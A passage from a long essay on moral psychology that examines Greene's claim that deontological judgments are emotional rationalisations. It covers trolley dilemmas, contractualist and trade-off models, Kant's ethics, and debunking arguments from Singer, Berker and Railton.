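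The evidence from children is weaker. Children aged four to eleven were more likely to let a boy take a stone from a path if no other child wanted one. But of the 180 children who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer both times, while 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

### Rules as substitutes for bargaining

Levine, Chater and colleagues extended this approach into a general theory of moral thinking in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They propose that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements they could all accept. Negotiating every case would take too long, so people use shortcuts, such as imagining how a negotiation would go or applying a rule that usually leads to a similar result. On this view, following rules and weighing consequences are both ways of approximating an agreement.

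The division people agree on can differ from the one with the largest total value. Suppose two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. A standard solution in bargaining theory maximises the product of the two gains. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is highest when x is 5, so the first person gets $5 and the second gets $10. Experiments suggest that people negotiating how to divide resources often end up close to this solution and consider it fair.

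The footbridge case is harder for the theory because the answer depends on when the imagined negotiation takes place. If the six people negotiated on the spot, the man on the bridge would gain nothing from being pushed and would refuse. If they negotiated before anyone knew where they would be standing, each would have a five-in-six chance of being on the track, and they might all agree to pushing.

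*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. In one, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argued that the theory has trouble explaining judgments about animals and people not yet born, who can't bargain with anyone. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compared contractualism with global consequentialism as an account of morality's function. Their challenge is serious because a consequentialist could equally well explain rules as shortcuts to the best results. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), which concerns how people choose between shortcuts, points out that learned responses to actions continue to influence people's decisions, so the choice can't depend only on how much thinking they can do.

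### Weighing a rule against the outcome

Most of these theories explain where a rule comes from or how people recognise that it applies. People also have to decide what to do when following the rule would lead to deaths.

In 2016, Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed that people look for the moral judgment that fits best with everything else they believe. They called this account deontological coherence. Ruth, for example, is deciding whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five people. She may believe that the man has a right to life, that the five need help and that his body would stop the trolley. Some of these beliefs support pushing him and others oppose it. As she starts to favour one answer, she becomes more confident in the beliefs that support it and less confident in the others. By the time she refuses to push him, she may be surer of his rights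 and less sure that pushing him would work.

Holyoak and Dan Simon found this kind of change in 1999, when they asked students to judge a company's libel suit against an investor who had criticised it online. As the students moved towards a verdict, they became more convinced by the arguments for it, even arguments about unrelated points. The same process could explain why it is hard to tell whether people condemn Julie and Mark because they expect harm or expect harm because they condemn them, since each belief may strengthen the other. The account's weakness is that a network of beliefs with enough adjustable connections can fit almost any judgment, unless researchers measure the connections beforehand.

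In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) made the more precise proposal that the mind unconsciously ranks the possible solutions to a dilemma by how right they seem and picks the highest-ranked one available. To test this, they needed a dilemma with more than two answers. In their story, one country is certain to win a war. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs and kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender at once and almost all the soldiers will live. It can also choose something in between.

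The researchers gave 1,745 American adults 21 versions of this dilemma with different numbers, then the same 21 after changing whether the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Seventy-one percent of participants chose at least once to kill some of the civilians but not all of them. If Ruth's rule against killing innocent people were an alarm that she couldn't weigh against anything else, she should never make that choice.

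The compromises were also consistent. Someone who prefers one outcome to a second shouldn't later prefer the second when she could have the first. Across 21 versions, a person could contradict herself in this way up to 152 times. The median number of contradictions was 61 for simulated participants who answered at random and zero for real participants who compromised.

Participants' answers also changed sensibly with the facts. In the model that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers, a weight of 0.5 on civilians' lives means they count the same as soldiers'. The weight was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.49 when the civilians had supported it and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

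Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had not explained how the compromises could be so consistent. They have a point, because he had said that people can't weigh alarm emotions against other considerations. If he revised his theory to allow this, he would need to explain how people do it.

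The evidence that these judgments are intuitive is much weaker. The researchers argued that nobody could stay consistent by deliberating, since that would mean keeping track of up to 435 comparisons, but they didn't use time pressure or cognitive load to test whether the judgments were intuitive. A participant could have decided to spare about half the civilians every time. Apart from rounding, this policy would keep her consistent without remembering earlier answers. It can't explain all the results, because people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, it shows that simple conscious policies can produce consistent compromises.

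### Principles that shape feelings

Some people apply moral principles that they can state. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, asked 336 people, mostly students, about lying, stealing, torture and three other kinds of act. They could say that each was never permissible, permissible if it did more good than harm, or obligatory if it did more good than harm. Most people gave a mixture of answers. Those who gave more consequentialist answers were somewhat more willing to accept flipping the switch and pushing the man in trolley problems (correlations between 0.17 and 0.36).

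When participants saw the two cases side by side, only the more consequentialist half rated them more similarly. If the comparison had simply made people reflect, it should have affected everyone. Lombrozo took this as evidence that principles partly cause judgments. She acknowledged that people may instead have based their principles on their past judgments, or that both may come from something else, such as how much a person relies on emotion.

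She also described research on vegetarians that bears on claim 1, that emotion causes deontological judgments. People who give up meat for moral reasons can gradually become disgusted by it. Such a person may refuse a bacon sandwich because it revolts her, but a moral argument led to the revulsion. Ruth's dread at the thought of pushing could have a similar history. Emotion would then have caused her judgment, as claim 1 requires, but her principle would have caused the emotion. The studies of vmPFC patients are compatible with this, because the damage could remove the feeling whatever had produced it. The fishing study is harder to reconcile with claim 1. Many participants made a characteristically deontological judgment, condemning an act that would do no harm, even though there was little in the story to alarm them.

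These accounts also weaken the usual evidence for claim 3, that people produce their reasons after they have judged. Someone who answers instantly and can't explain why may still be following a rule, just as she follows the rules of grammar. People can also sometimes recognise the right explanation when they see it. Levine and colleagues offered a separate group several reasons why John shouldn't use the hook, and 86% found it convincing that the outcome would be bad if everyone did the same, which was the consideration that had changed other people's judgments.

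However, people who follow an unconscious rule may still give a false reason for their judgment. If Ruth refuses to push the man but would drop him through a trapdoor, she may be following a rule against shoving people that she learned as a child, rather than the principle she states.

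## Whether the charge of rationalisation applies to Kant's ethics

According to claim 4, deontological philosophers have mostly invented principles to justify what they already felt, as Ruth may have done, but with more skill. Greene took his chapter's title from Friedrich Nietzsche, who joked that Kant wanted to prove ordinary people right in a way that would baffle them.

### What Kant held

Kant argued in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a morally good action must conform to the moral law and also be done for the law's sake. Otherwise, the action conforms to the law only by luck. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices to keep his customers would cheat them if he could get away with it. Someone who helps others because he enjoys it has a kinder motive, but he may stop when the enjoyment fades. Kant thought that helping others has moral worth when a person does it because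 it is his duty.

To find out what duty requires, Kant asked whether a person could will the policy behind an action (its "maxim") as a law for everyone. Kant applied this test to a man who can get a loan only by promising to repay it, which he knows he can't do:

1. The man states his policy: when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I never will.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone who needs money does the same, as if by a law of nature.
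3. In that world, nobody would believe such a promise, so nobody could get a loan by making one.
4. His policy therefore works only if other people don't follow it, and he can't consistently will it as a law for everyone.

The people who disapproved of John's fishing hook seem to have asked how bad things would be if everyone used one. Kant's objection to borrowing money on a false promise is different. It would hold even if the world were better off without loans, because the policy would defeat itself if everyone adopted it.

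Kant also expressed the moral law as a requirement to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for some ways of using people. An honest borrower also uses the lender to get money, but the lender knows what is going on and can agree to it. The dishonest borrower takes away that choice. Ruth's version, that nobody may use another person as a tool, leaves out "merely" and so forbids more than Kant did.

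Kant refused to base the moral law on feeling. He looked for the ground of obligation in pure reason instead of human nature, and he wanted no laws "whispered" to reason by "an implanted sense". But he also thought that recognising the moral law produces a feeling, which he called respect. He discussed it at length in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), in passages that Frierson (2016), in *Kantian Feeling*, reads partly as empirical psychology. On Kant's account, the thought of the law painfully humbles our self-conceit but also inspires something like admiration, and respect can move people to do their duty.

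According to the course notes *Kant's ethics*, Kant also held that everyone naturally has some sympathy and that we ought to choose to share other people's feelings. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he advised people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because what they see there can strengthen their sympathy and help them do what duty alone might not get them to do.

Strong feelings in someone who keeps a promise would therefore not count against Kant's ethics. Roman Altshuler made this point in the comments on *Rationalizing Emotions and The Moral Behavior of Kantians* (2008), a blog post by Eric Schwitzgebel about Greene's chapter. Schwitzgebel agreed, but thought it more telling that deontological judgments seemed to be faster and to involve less activity in brain areas linked to reasoning. The evidence about speed has since been discredited.

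### Greene's four steps

Greene's case against deontological philosophy goes like this:

1. Deontology is a psychological natural kind, and its hidden essence is a pattern of emotional response.
2. People tend to invent reasons for responses they can't explain.
3. Deontological theories match our emotions too closely for this to be a coincidence.
4. The best explanation is that the theories are rationalisations of those emotions.

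A natural kind is a category that exists in nature regardless of how people define it. Greene's story about water and ice was meant to show that deontology might be one, with an emotional structure underneath its rules, rights and duties. To support the claim that deontology is a natural kind, Greene needs more than the story. He needs evidence that emotion explains deontological theories, much as molecular structure explains how ice and water behave.

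The second step draws on experiments like the one with the stockings. Greene adds that the idea of a right expresses an alarm especially well, because a right, like an alarm, isn't supposed to depend on details such as the man's age.

The third step relies on the example of Alice, who liked only very tall men, whatever she said about their wit. Greene thinks emotion predicts philosophers' conclusions in the same way:

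| What the philosophers defend | What people feel |
|---|---|
| Thomson and Frances Kamm: a theory of rights that permits flipping the switch but forbids pushing the man | Pushing is horrifying and flipping the switch is not |
| Colin McGinn and Kamm: a duty to save a child drowning nearby, but no comparable duty to starving children overseas | The nearby child moves us much more |
| Kant and others: wrongdoers deserve punishment even if it does no good | We want wrongdoers to suffer |

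Kant could have explained why people's feelings match the moral law by supposing that God gave them feelings that point towards it. Greene argues that most philosophers today can't say this, and so have to explain how evolution and culture gave us feelings that happen to agree with moral truths discovered independently by reason. He thinks it is much simpler to suppose that philosophers shaped their theories to fit their feelings.

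### Masturbation and the murderer at the door

Greene's best evidence about Kant himself is a passage on masturbation. Kant wrote that its wrongness strikes everyone as soon as they think of it, then admitted that it is "not so easy" to demonstrate this by reason. He settled on the argument that a man who masturbates uses himself merely as a means to satisfy an animal drive. This is much like the interviews about Julie and Mark, in which people condemned the act first and then looked for a reason. The argument is also bad, since it would seem to condemn eating a second slice of cake. Greene is probably right that Kant was rationalising here.

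Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to the murderer at the door counts against the charge of rationalisation. If he had built his theory to justify his feelings, he probably would not have reached a conclusion that nearly everyone finds wrong. Greene accepts this and credits Kant with "true intellectual integrity". But he treats the case as an exception that supports his general claim, because Kant's modern followers find it embarrassing and argue that Kant misapplied his own theory. Greene says to "follow the emotions" to predict which parts of Kant they will reject.

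This moves the charge from Kant to his followers, and it isn't conclusive against them either. Anyone who reaches an absurd result has good reason to look for a mistake, and some Kantians think they have found one. Christine Korsgaard has argued that a lie to the murderer can pass Kant's test, because the murderer assumes that you don't know what he is planning and so would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. This is a real argument about how the test works, but the test's result depends on how one describes the policy, and philosophers who can choose the description have a lot of freedom to reach the answer they wanted.

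Schwitzgebel suggested looking for a case in which most deontologists today reject the common-sense judgment. If there is no such case, he thought, Greene's point might still stand. This is a better test than the case of the murderer, because it concerns deontology as people now defend it.

### Do philosophers confabulate?

Mihailov's *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?* distinguishes two senses of "rationalisation". A philosopher may look for principles that organise our intuitions, which is sensible if the intuitions are reliable. Or she may confabulate, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. Only confabulation is faulty reasoning in itself, so Greene needs evidence that philosophers do it.

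Mihailov doubts that Greene's experiments provide this evidence. Most of them involved no alarm. People don't feel strongly, for example, about where a pair of stockings is on a table. The story of Julie and Mark did provoke strong feelings, but many of the people interviewed gave up their reasons when challenged, whereas philosophers defend theirs for decades.

Mihailov also argues that alarms should make confabulation less likely. Nisbett and Wilson thought people usually report the cause of a response correctly if the cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. Ruth's dread is hard to miss, and the prospect of killing someone is a plausible cause of it, so she should be able to say what moved her.

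This is only half convincing. Ruth may know that she felt dread without knowing which feature of the case set it off. In one of Greene's examples, men who had just crossed a frightening bridge were more than twice as likely as others to phone an attractive experimenter and ask her out. Many seem to have mistaken their fear for attraction. Mihailov replies that people overlook their fear because it isn't a plausible cause of attraction. But people may overlook personal force for the same reason, since using one's own muscles isn't a plausible ground for thinking a killing wrong.

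Unlike shoppers, philosophers have years to think and colleagues who look for mistakes in their arguments. Even so, experiments have found that the order in which philosophers saw cases affected the principles they endorsed. But being swayed by order is much less serious than inventing a theory to justify a feeling, and no experiment has shown that philosophers do that.

Even when someone does confabulate, the general belief she appeals to may be true. In one study that Mihailov mentions, adrenaline given without their knowledge kept people awake, and they blamed nerves about the next day. They were wrong about that night, but nerves do keep people awake. Mihailov also argues that a deontological confabulation can sound plausible only if deontological norms have worked well in other cases, which gives deontology some initial support. This overstates the support, since an explanation can also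 sound plausible because everyone shares the same false belief, a possibility that Mihailov acknowledges.

### How close is the match?

Alice's height rule predicts nearly all her choices, whereas emotional alarm at close-up harm can't predict most of deontology. Greene could add more emotions to his list, but the philosopher Richard Dean argues in *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* that they would then often conflict. For example, a teacher may feel that she must mark her students' essays carefully and also that she must spend the evening with her children. Because these feelings conflict, they can't predict which action a theory will require.

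Theories of punishment also do not simply endorse anger. Even "an eye for an eye" limits the punishment, because a man who has lost an eye may want to kill the person responsible. Legal procedures and sentencing rules exist largely to stop victims' anger from determining the punishment.

*Deontology Defended* (Heinzelmann, 2018) disputes Greene's match between deontological judgments and alarm emotions. Telling the truth at great personal cost usually means acting against a strong emotion, and a polite lie may set off no alarm. Refusing to flip the switch in the loop case is a deontological answer, although flipping it involves no close-up violence. The danger to the five could also set off an alarm and make someone flip the switch. Heinzelmann objects that Greene has no independent evidence for his distinction between alarm and currency emotions. Without such evidence, he could call an emotion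 an alarm whenever it led to a deontological answer.

She suggests that emotion drives all moral judgments. She notes, for example, that giving to charity is associated with activity in brain regions linked to emotion. This suggestion is weaker than her criticism of Greene, because it relies on the same kind of reverse inference as his early scans. She would also have to explain why damage to the vmPFC changed patients' answers to the footbridge case but not to the switch case.

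Greene's best reply is that the judgments consequentialism and deontology share don't matter. Both condemn tax evasion, for example, so he only needs to explain why they disagree about the footbridge case. This is reasonable, but it narrows the charge, because emotion might explain why philosophers forbid killing one person to save five without explaining the rest of Kant's ethics.

Kant also said that he worked in the opposite order. As Dean notes, he condemned philosophers who start from intuitions about particular cases. He started from general ideas, such as the idea that moral requirements are commands that apply to everyone, and didn't publish a detailed account of particular duties until twelve years after the *Groundwork*. The gap is weak evidence, since he had lectured on ethics for years and surely had opinions about lying before the *Groundwork* appeared in 1785. His general ideas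 may also owe something to emotion, since an emotional alarm can fairly be described as feeling like a command that holds whatever you want. That would be a more interesting version of Greene's hypothesis, but nobody has tested it.

### Respect for persons

Many Kantians would say that Greene misses the point because deontology is really about respect for persons. Greene compares this to a believer who says that her religion is really about love. She may be describing her experience accurately, but atheists value love too, so love can't be what makes her religion distinctive. He argues that respect for persons doesn't make deontology distinctive either, because consequentialists respect persons by giving everyone's well-being equal weight.

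Mark Timmons, in a commentary published with Greene's chapter, answers that Kantians mean something different by respect. In Greene's sense, a surgeon with five dying patients respects a healthy man if he counts the man's life equally with theirs, and he may then kill the man for his organs. On the Kantian view, a person has a kind of value that we must respect rather than try to increase, so the killing wrongs the man even though it saves more people.

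This does distinguish the theories, but Greene also objects that "respect" fails the same test as Ruth's principle. People who cite respect as their reason for not pushing the man will often flip the switch in the loop case. Timmons replies that the right principle may be complicated, or may be one that other duties can sometimes outweigh. Either is possible, but each time a philosopher adjusts her principle to fit her reactions, it becomes harder to tell whether she is discovering the right principle or rationalising those reactions.

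Timmons also offers a way to avoid the supposed coincidence. Constructivists such as T. M. Scanlon think moral truth consists of the principles we would accept after ideal reflection. If that reflection starts from our intuitions, we should expect the principles to resemble them.

Greene's answer is "garbage in, garbage out". If reflection leaves the emotional intuitions in place, the resulting "truth" inherits their faults. If it removes them, the remaining theory may be utilitarian, which Greene would welcome. The first objection holds only if the intuitions are in fact faulty, and Dean argues that the scans don't show this. In the 2004 study, brain areas linked to control were more active when people gave deontological answers to hard dilemmas than when they answered easy ones, yet Greene doesn't distrust the easy answers. To discredit the intuitions, Greene needs his further claim that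 they respond to morally irrelevant factors.

### What Kantian ethics asks of psychology

Kleingeld (2014), in *Debunking Confabulation*, objects more simply that the argument against Kantian ethics begs the question. We can call a theory a *mere* rationalisation only if it has no good justification, and Kantians and their critics disagree about whether Kant's theory has one. Alice's case seems so clear because we already assume that height has nothing to do with wit. If Kant's principles do have a good justification, our strong feelings about breaking them may show that we have absorbed a rational insight through education and social life.

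On this view, Kantian ethics doesn't depend on evidence that people judge without emotion. Kleingeld still thinks empirical facts matter morally. For instance, a Kantian who learns that people easily overlook distant suffering has a reason to try to notice it.

Greene would say that he is offering only the best explanation of the evidence, not a proof. That is fair, but how good his explanation is depends on how good Kant's arguments are. Someone who finds them convincing already has another explanation of why philosophers accept them. In his later book *Moral Tribes* (2013), which Heinzelmann quotes, Greene writes that no moral controversy has ever been settled by a proof from first principles, and that nobody has turned Kant's arguments into rigorous proofs. But utilitarians have no such proof either.

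### The same charge against consequentialism

Greene agrees with Hume that all moral judgment needs some emotion, so he can't exempt consequentialism from the charge of rationalisation by calling it unemotional. A critic could easily add a row to his table, pairing the abstract utilitarian theory that suffering is bad whoever suffers with the sympathy people happen to feel for those who suffer. Greene explains our moral emotions by the advantages of helping relatives and cooperating with others, and that explanation covers sympathy as well as alarm.

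He replies that consequentialists follow their theory even where their feelings oppose it. They conclude that we should push the man, and that people in rich countries should give up many comforts to help strangers. People who wanted to justify their feelings would probably not have come up with such a demanding theory. But Kant's verdict on the murderer also went against feeling, so consequentialism differs from Kant's ethics here only in degree.

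Consequentialists also adjust their theories. In the discussion on Schwitzgebel's blog, one reader pointed out that many of them now use consequences to assess rules or character traits instead of single acts. A rule against killing patients for their organs probably has good consequences, so a consequentialist who assesses rules can condemn the surgeon. Anyone who took Greene's advice to follow the emotions would have predicted this change too.

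Mihailov suggests that weighing costs and benefits may be more open to confabulation than responding to an emotional alarm. People who combine several pieces of information often misjudge how much each one influenced them, and they tend to overstate minor factors and understate major ones. Tom might sincerely report weighing the number of lives, the man's age and the chance of failure, when the number of lives alone had decided the matter. His mistake would not bear on whether utilitarianism is true, and if Ruth were mistaken about her reasons, that would not bear on whether Kant's ethics is true either.

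Greene thinks consequentialist principles provide the best available standard for public decisions, though he doesn't claim that consequentialism is true. To defend that standard, he would have to show that deontological principles lead to worse decisions, which he can't do by finding out where those principles came from.

### How a theory began and whether it is sound

A mathematician may believe a theorem because it is beautiful and find the proof years later. Her motive doesn't count against the proof, because other people can check every step. Readers can check Kant's argument about the false promise in much the same way, without considering his feelings. They can ask whether lending would collapse if everyone made false promises to repay, or whether lenders would just demand security. They can also ask whether a policy that fails Kant's test must be wrong. Likewise, his argument about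 masturbation fails on its merits, whether or not the subject disgusted him.

An argument's origins matter more when a feeling supplies one of its premises. Philosophers such as Kamm defend their principles largely by showing that they match our intuitions about particular cases. If those intuitions are unreliable, the principles lose much of their support. Kant's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it relies more on general ideas about duty than on verdicts about cases. Claim 4 therefore looks true of some of Kant's arguments and may be true of some modern theories, but Greene has not shown that it is true of Kant's ethics as a whole.

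If Ruth chose her principle because it fitted her alarm about the footbridge case, the fit is no extra evidence that the principle is right. She needs another argument for it, or support from a case she didn't have in mind when she chose it.

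## Whether the origin of a moral intuition counts against it

Claim 5 is that deontological intuitions themselves deserve less trust because of how they arise. If it is true, it counts against both Ruth's refusal to push the man and the reason she gives.

A debunking argument tries to remove the support for a belief by showing how the belief came about. Suppose a thermometer reads 30 degrees, and you notice that it hangs above a radiator. The room may still be at 30 degrees, but the reading no longer gives you a reason to think so. Likewise, debunking Ruth's intuition that pushing is wrong would show that the intuition is no evidence for that conclusion, though pushing could still be wrong.

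An evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit an attitude. Greene sees nothing wrong with loving adopted children or using birth control, although neither spreads a person's genes. A debunker has to find a fault in how the intuition works.

### The pond and the footbridge

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer imagined a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by ought to wade in, even if it muddies her clothes. Singer concluded that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. People who buy luxuries could spend the money on saving children overseas, so his principle demands far more of them than most accept.

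Greene considers and rejects several reasons for treating the drowning child and the distant child differently. If it mattered that the distant child is foreign, a tourist could let a child drown abroad. If it mattered that other people could help, everyone in a crowd around the pond would be excused. If some aid is wasted, we should look for better aid. He thinks we treat the children differently because the child in the pond is close by. Our ancestors could come across a drowning child, but they could never save anonymous strangers at a modest cost.

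Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), used the same idea to explain the footbridge case. People have been able to kill by pushing for millions of years, but by diverting trolleys for only a century or two. He could see no moral significance in that difference. Put together, his argument and Greene's run as follows:

1. People object to pushing the man, but not to flipping the switch, because pushing is up close and personal.
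2. Whether a harm is up close and personal does not matter morally.
3. The intuition against pushing therefore responds to something that does not matter morally.
4. It therefore deserves little weight, and so do principles designed to fit it.

Singer's argument about the pond has the same structure, but here he keeps the response people have up close and extends it to distant children, whereas in the footbridge case he rejects the response people have up close and keeps the one they have at a distance. The irrelevance of closeness implies only that the two cases in each pair should get the same answer, so it can't justify both choices.

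*Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, in which Singer introduced the pond, also depends on an intuition about a case. He uses the claim about the drowning child to support his general principle, as *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out. Yet in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, he calls it "so evidently erroneous" to think that we must test moral theories against our intuitions. He could reply that his principle is plausible without the pond, but readers whom the pond persuades are relying on the kind of response he tells them to distrust in the footbridge case.

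Singer also challenged intuitions about cases other than trolley problems. Critics of utilitarianism often describe a sheriff who could stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Most people think that would be wrong, and the critics treat this intuition as evidence against the theory. Singer replied that a moral theory is meant to tell us what to do, not to explain our existing opinions, so it may reject many of them. That is reasonable, but the argument from closeness doesn't justify dismissing the intuition about the sheriff, because he can frame a man with a forged document and never touch him.

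### What the brain scans add

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, thought that something like the dual-process theory might well be true, but denied that it discredits deontological intuitions. His main objection concerns the second premise, that closeness is morally irrelevant. No experiment can show this, because it is itself a moral intuition. Once we accept it and know that closeness affects people's answers, the argument works just as well without any claims about emotion or the brain.

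Berker imagines discovering that the same part of the brain is active when people make an elementary mistake in logic and when they judge that killing babies is wrong. Nobody would conclude that killing babies is all right. We might look for the same mistake in the moral judgment, but we would have to find it by examining the reasoning. On this view, brain scans can help us decide where to look for an error but cannot show that there is one.

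This is a convincing objection to relying on brain scans, but some of the science is still relevant. The first premise is about what affects people's answers, and the experiments with hands, poles and trapdoors were a sensible way to test it.

Berker doubts that those experiments settled the matter. The researchers did not ask, for instance, whether people would object equally to forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint or tricking him into stepping backwards. Participants who weren't certain that the sacrifice would save the five were also more likely to reject it, and any theory should count the chance of success as morally relevant.

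Closeness also fails to explain some of deontologists' judgments. Berker mentions a case of Kamm's in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. You can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although the killing is close and takes muscular effort. If deontological intuitions respond to something subtler than closeness, that feature may matter morally. Greene's later experiments suggested that it could be whether the death is a means of saving the others, because personal force affected people's judgments mainly when it was. Many philosophers think this difference is morally relevant.

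Even if deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features, utilitarian ones may overlook some that matter. If the one person on the side track in the trolley problem were your daughter, counting lives would still favour diverting the trolley, but most people would think the relationship makes a difference.

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell defended Greene by pointing out that the two criticisms aren't equally controversial. Utilitarians deny that a person's life matters more because she is your daughter, whereas hardly any deontologist would claim that muscular force makes a killing worse. Greene's argument therefore starts from a premise both sides accept. This is an advantage, but it doesn't show that utilitarians are right to give your daughter's life no extra weight.

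Greene has also replied that utilitarian judgments are less likely to go wrong in this way, because people reach them by consciously applying a principle. But someone can consciously apply a principle that leaves out something important. The reply also depends on people having to deliberate to reach utilitarian answers, and most people in the two-response experiments did not need to.

### Juries and incest

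In a 2014 article, Greene described a "direct route" and an "indirect route" from psychology to ethics. Lott (2016) explains and rejects both in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*. On the direct route, scientists find out what influences a judgment, and we decide whether it should. If research shows that a defendant's race influences juries in death-penalty cases, and we think it shouldn't, we can conclude that these juries sometimes decide badly.

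Greene recognised that the jury example applies a value most people already hold. To show that science can also challenge people's values, he added the case of Joe and Jane, siblings separated in childhood who meet as adults, fall in love and take precautions against having children. Greene argues that people's aversion to incest evolved to prevent genetic disease. Since Joe and Jane run no special risk of that, he concludes that we shouldn't condemn them unless we have another reason to.

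Lott replies that the evolutionary explanation of an intuition doesn't affect whether we should accept it. If incest harms families, for example, we have a reason to condemn it wherever our aversion came from. If we can find no reason to condemn it, we should stop, whatever the aversion's origin.

This would be right if an intuition could never be evidence by itself. But many philosophers think that if an act strongly seems wrong, that is some reason to believe it is wrong, even if nobody can yet explain why. For them, learning where the feeling came from can remove that reason, just as noticing the radiator removes the reason to trust the thermometer. The direct route may therefore work against someone whose only ground for condemning Joe and Jane is that what they did seems wrong, but it doesn't work against someone who has evidence that such relationships damage families.

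The argument works less well for the footbridge case because it doesn't show which answer to give up. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, set out the argument premise by premise and identify this gap. If closeness affects people's answers but doesn't matter morally, they may be too disturbed by pushing or not disturbed enough by flipping the switch. Greene recognised both possibilities.

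An official may sign eviction orders calmly for years, then feel appalled when she has to carry a family's furniture into the street. Her reactions are inconsistent, and it is plausible that her earlier calm was the mistake.

Dale and Gawronski conclude that the direct route supports only the modest claim that people's judgments about trolley cases are somewhat unreliable. That claim gives no reason to distrust deontological judgments more than utilitarian ones.

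### Unfamiliar problems

The indirect route is supposed to supply that reason. Greene argues as follows:

1. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, through our own experience, our culture's or our ancestors'.
2. Some moral problems are unfamiliar, in the sense that we have too little experience of any of these kinds.
3. It would take a "cognitive miracle" for our automatic responses to be reliable on those problems.
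4. Deontological judgments come mainly from automatic responses, and utilitarian judgments come mainly from conscious reasoning.
5. On unfamiliar problems, we should therefore trust utilitarian judgments more.

Greene's examples of unfamiliar problems include climate change, global poverty and terrorism. He suggests two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the facts.

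The fourth premise comes directly from the dual-process theory, so this argument avoids Berker's main objection but fails if the premise is false. Dale and Gawronski reject the premise because of results from the CNI model. That model has its own problems, but the two-response experiments, which don't use the model, also cast doubt on the premise. If Tom says "push" as automatically as Ruth says "don't", his intuition is no more informed by experience with runaway trolleys than hers is, and the argument gives us equal reason to distrust both intuitions.

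Greene could fall back on a soft version of the theory, but that would give utilitarian answers only a little more support, because on average deliberating barely changes people's answers.

It is also hard to tell which problems are unfamiliar. Nobody has practice with the footbridge case, but people have thousands of years' experience of others who want to sacrifice someone for the common good. To decide whether that experience is adequate, we would need to know what the intuition responds to and what it should respond to, and both are in dispute. People who agree about the facts still disagree about the death penalty, so Greene's second sign would class it as an unfamiliar problem, even though the practice is familiar.

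Even if the problem is unfamiliar, conscious reasoning need not lead to the utilitarian answer. Someone who asks whether everyone could make false promises is also reasoning consciously. In the experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, thinking about reasons strengthened deontological judgments. Greene's advice to think hard about climate change is sensible, but people can follow it without adding up good and bad consequences.

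### Can experience train a moral intuition?

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that the emotional system learns flexibly, so an intuition may reflect a great deal of evidence that a person couldn't list. He therefore disputes the idea that intuitions are crude responses to a few triggers.

His main example, which Greene retells in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has put strong evidence before the jury but increasingly senses that she isn't reaching them. She abandons her usual detached, meticulous style, speaks from the heart and wins. At first she could hardly have said what was wrong, but experience had taught her to notice signs she couldn't describe, much as it teaches chess experts to see a good move before they have worked out why it is good.

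Railton similarly defends people who condemn Julie and Mark but can't say why. They may be responding to the risk the siblings took with their relationship.

Greene agrees that learning shapes moral intuitions. He once suggested that the response to pushing was innate and specific to personal harm, but now thinks it probably comes mostly from general learning processes. He argues that learning produces good intuitions only under two conditions. First, the examples must resemble the cases in which the person will use the intuition. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Second, the feedback must reflect the right values. If her instructor favours fish that are challenging to catch and she wants fish to eat, she will learn to catch the wrong ones.

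The footbridge case may fail the first condition. When young Ruth pushed playmates, they cried and nobody benefited. Violence usually does more harm than good in real life, but the philosopher stipulates that this push does more good than harm. Her horror may therefore be a poor guide to this case, even if it is a good guide to ordinary pushing.

Greene thinks disputes between groups often fail the second condition. Each group trains its children to share its values, so strong feelings on both sides show only that the training worked. He has more confidence in intuitions about everyday cooperation within a group.

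*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* also argues that even if Railton is right that sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, philosophers who rely on them must still give reasons to trust those particular intuitions.

Those reasons are harder to give in ethics than in chess. A chess player who makes a bad move may lose the game, but someone who breaks a promise learns only that other people are angry, not whether she did wrong. A child brought up among slave owners could learn their moral feelings perfectly and still be wrong about slavery. Railton's account is still a good answer to anyone who dismisses intuitions merely because they are automatic or emotional. It most strongly supports intuitions about situations like lying to a friend, where people regularly see the effects of their actions and hear from those they have hurt.

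### Evolution and impartiality

Greene also uses evolution to argue against retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if punishing them does no good. Punishment helped our ancestors cooperate. People could have evolved to want the benefits of cooperation and work out when punishing would secure them, but a direct desire to punish was simpler. They would then feel that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not this was true.

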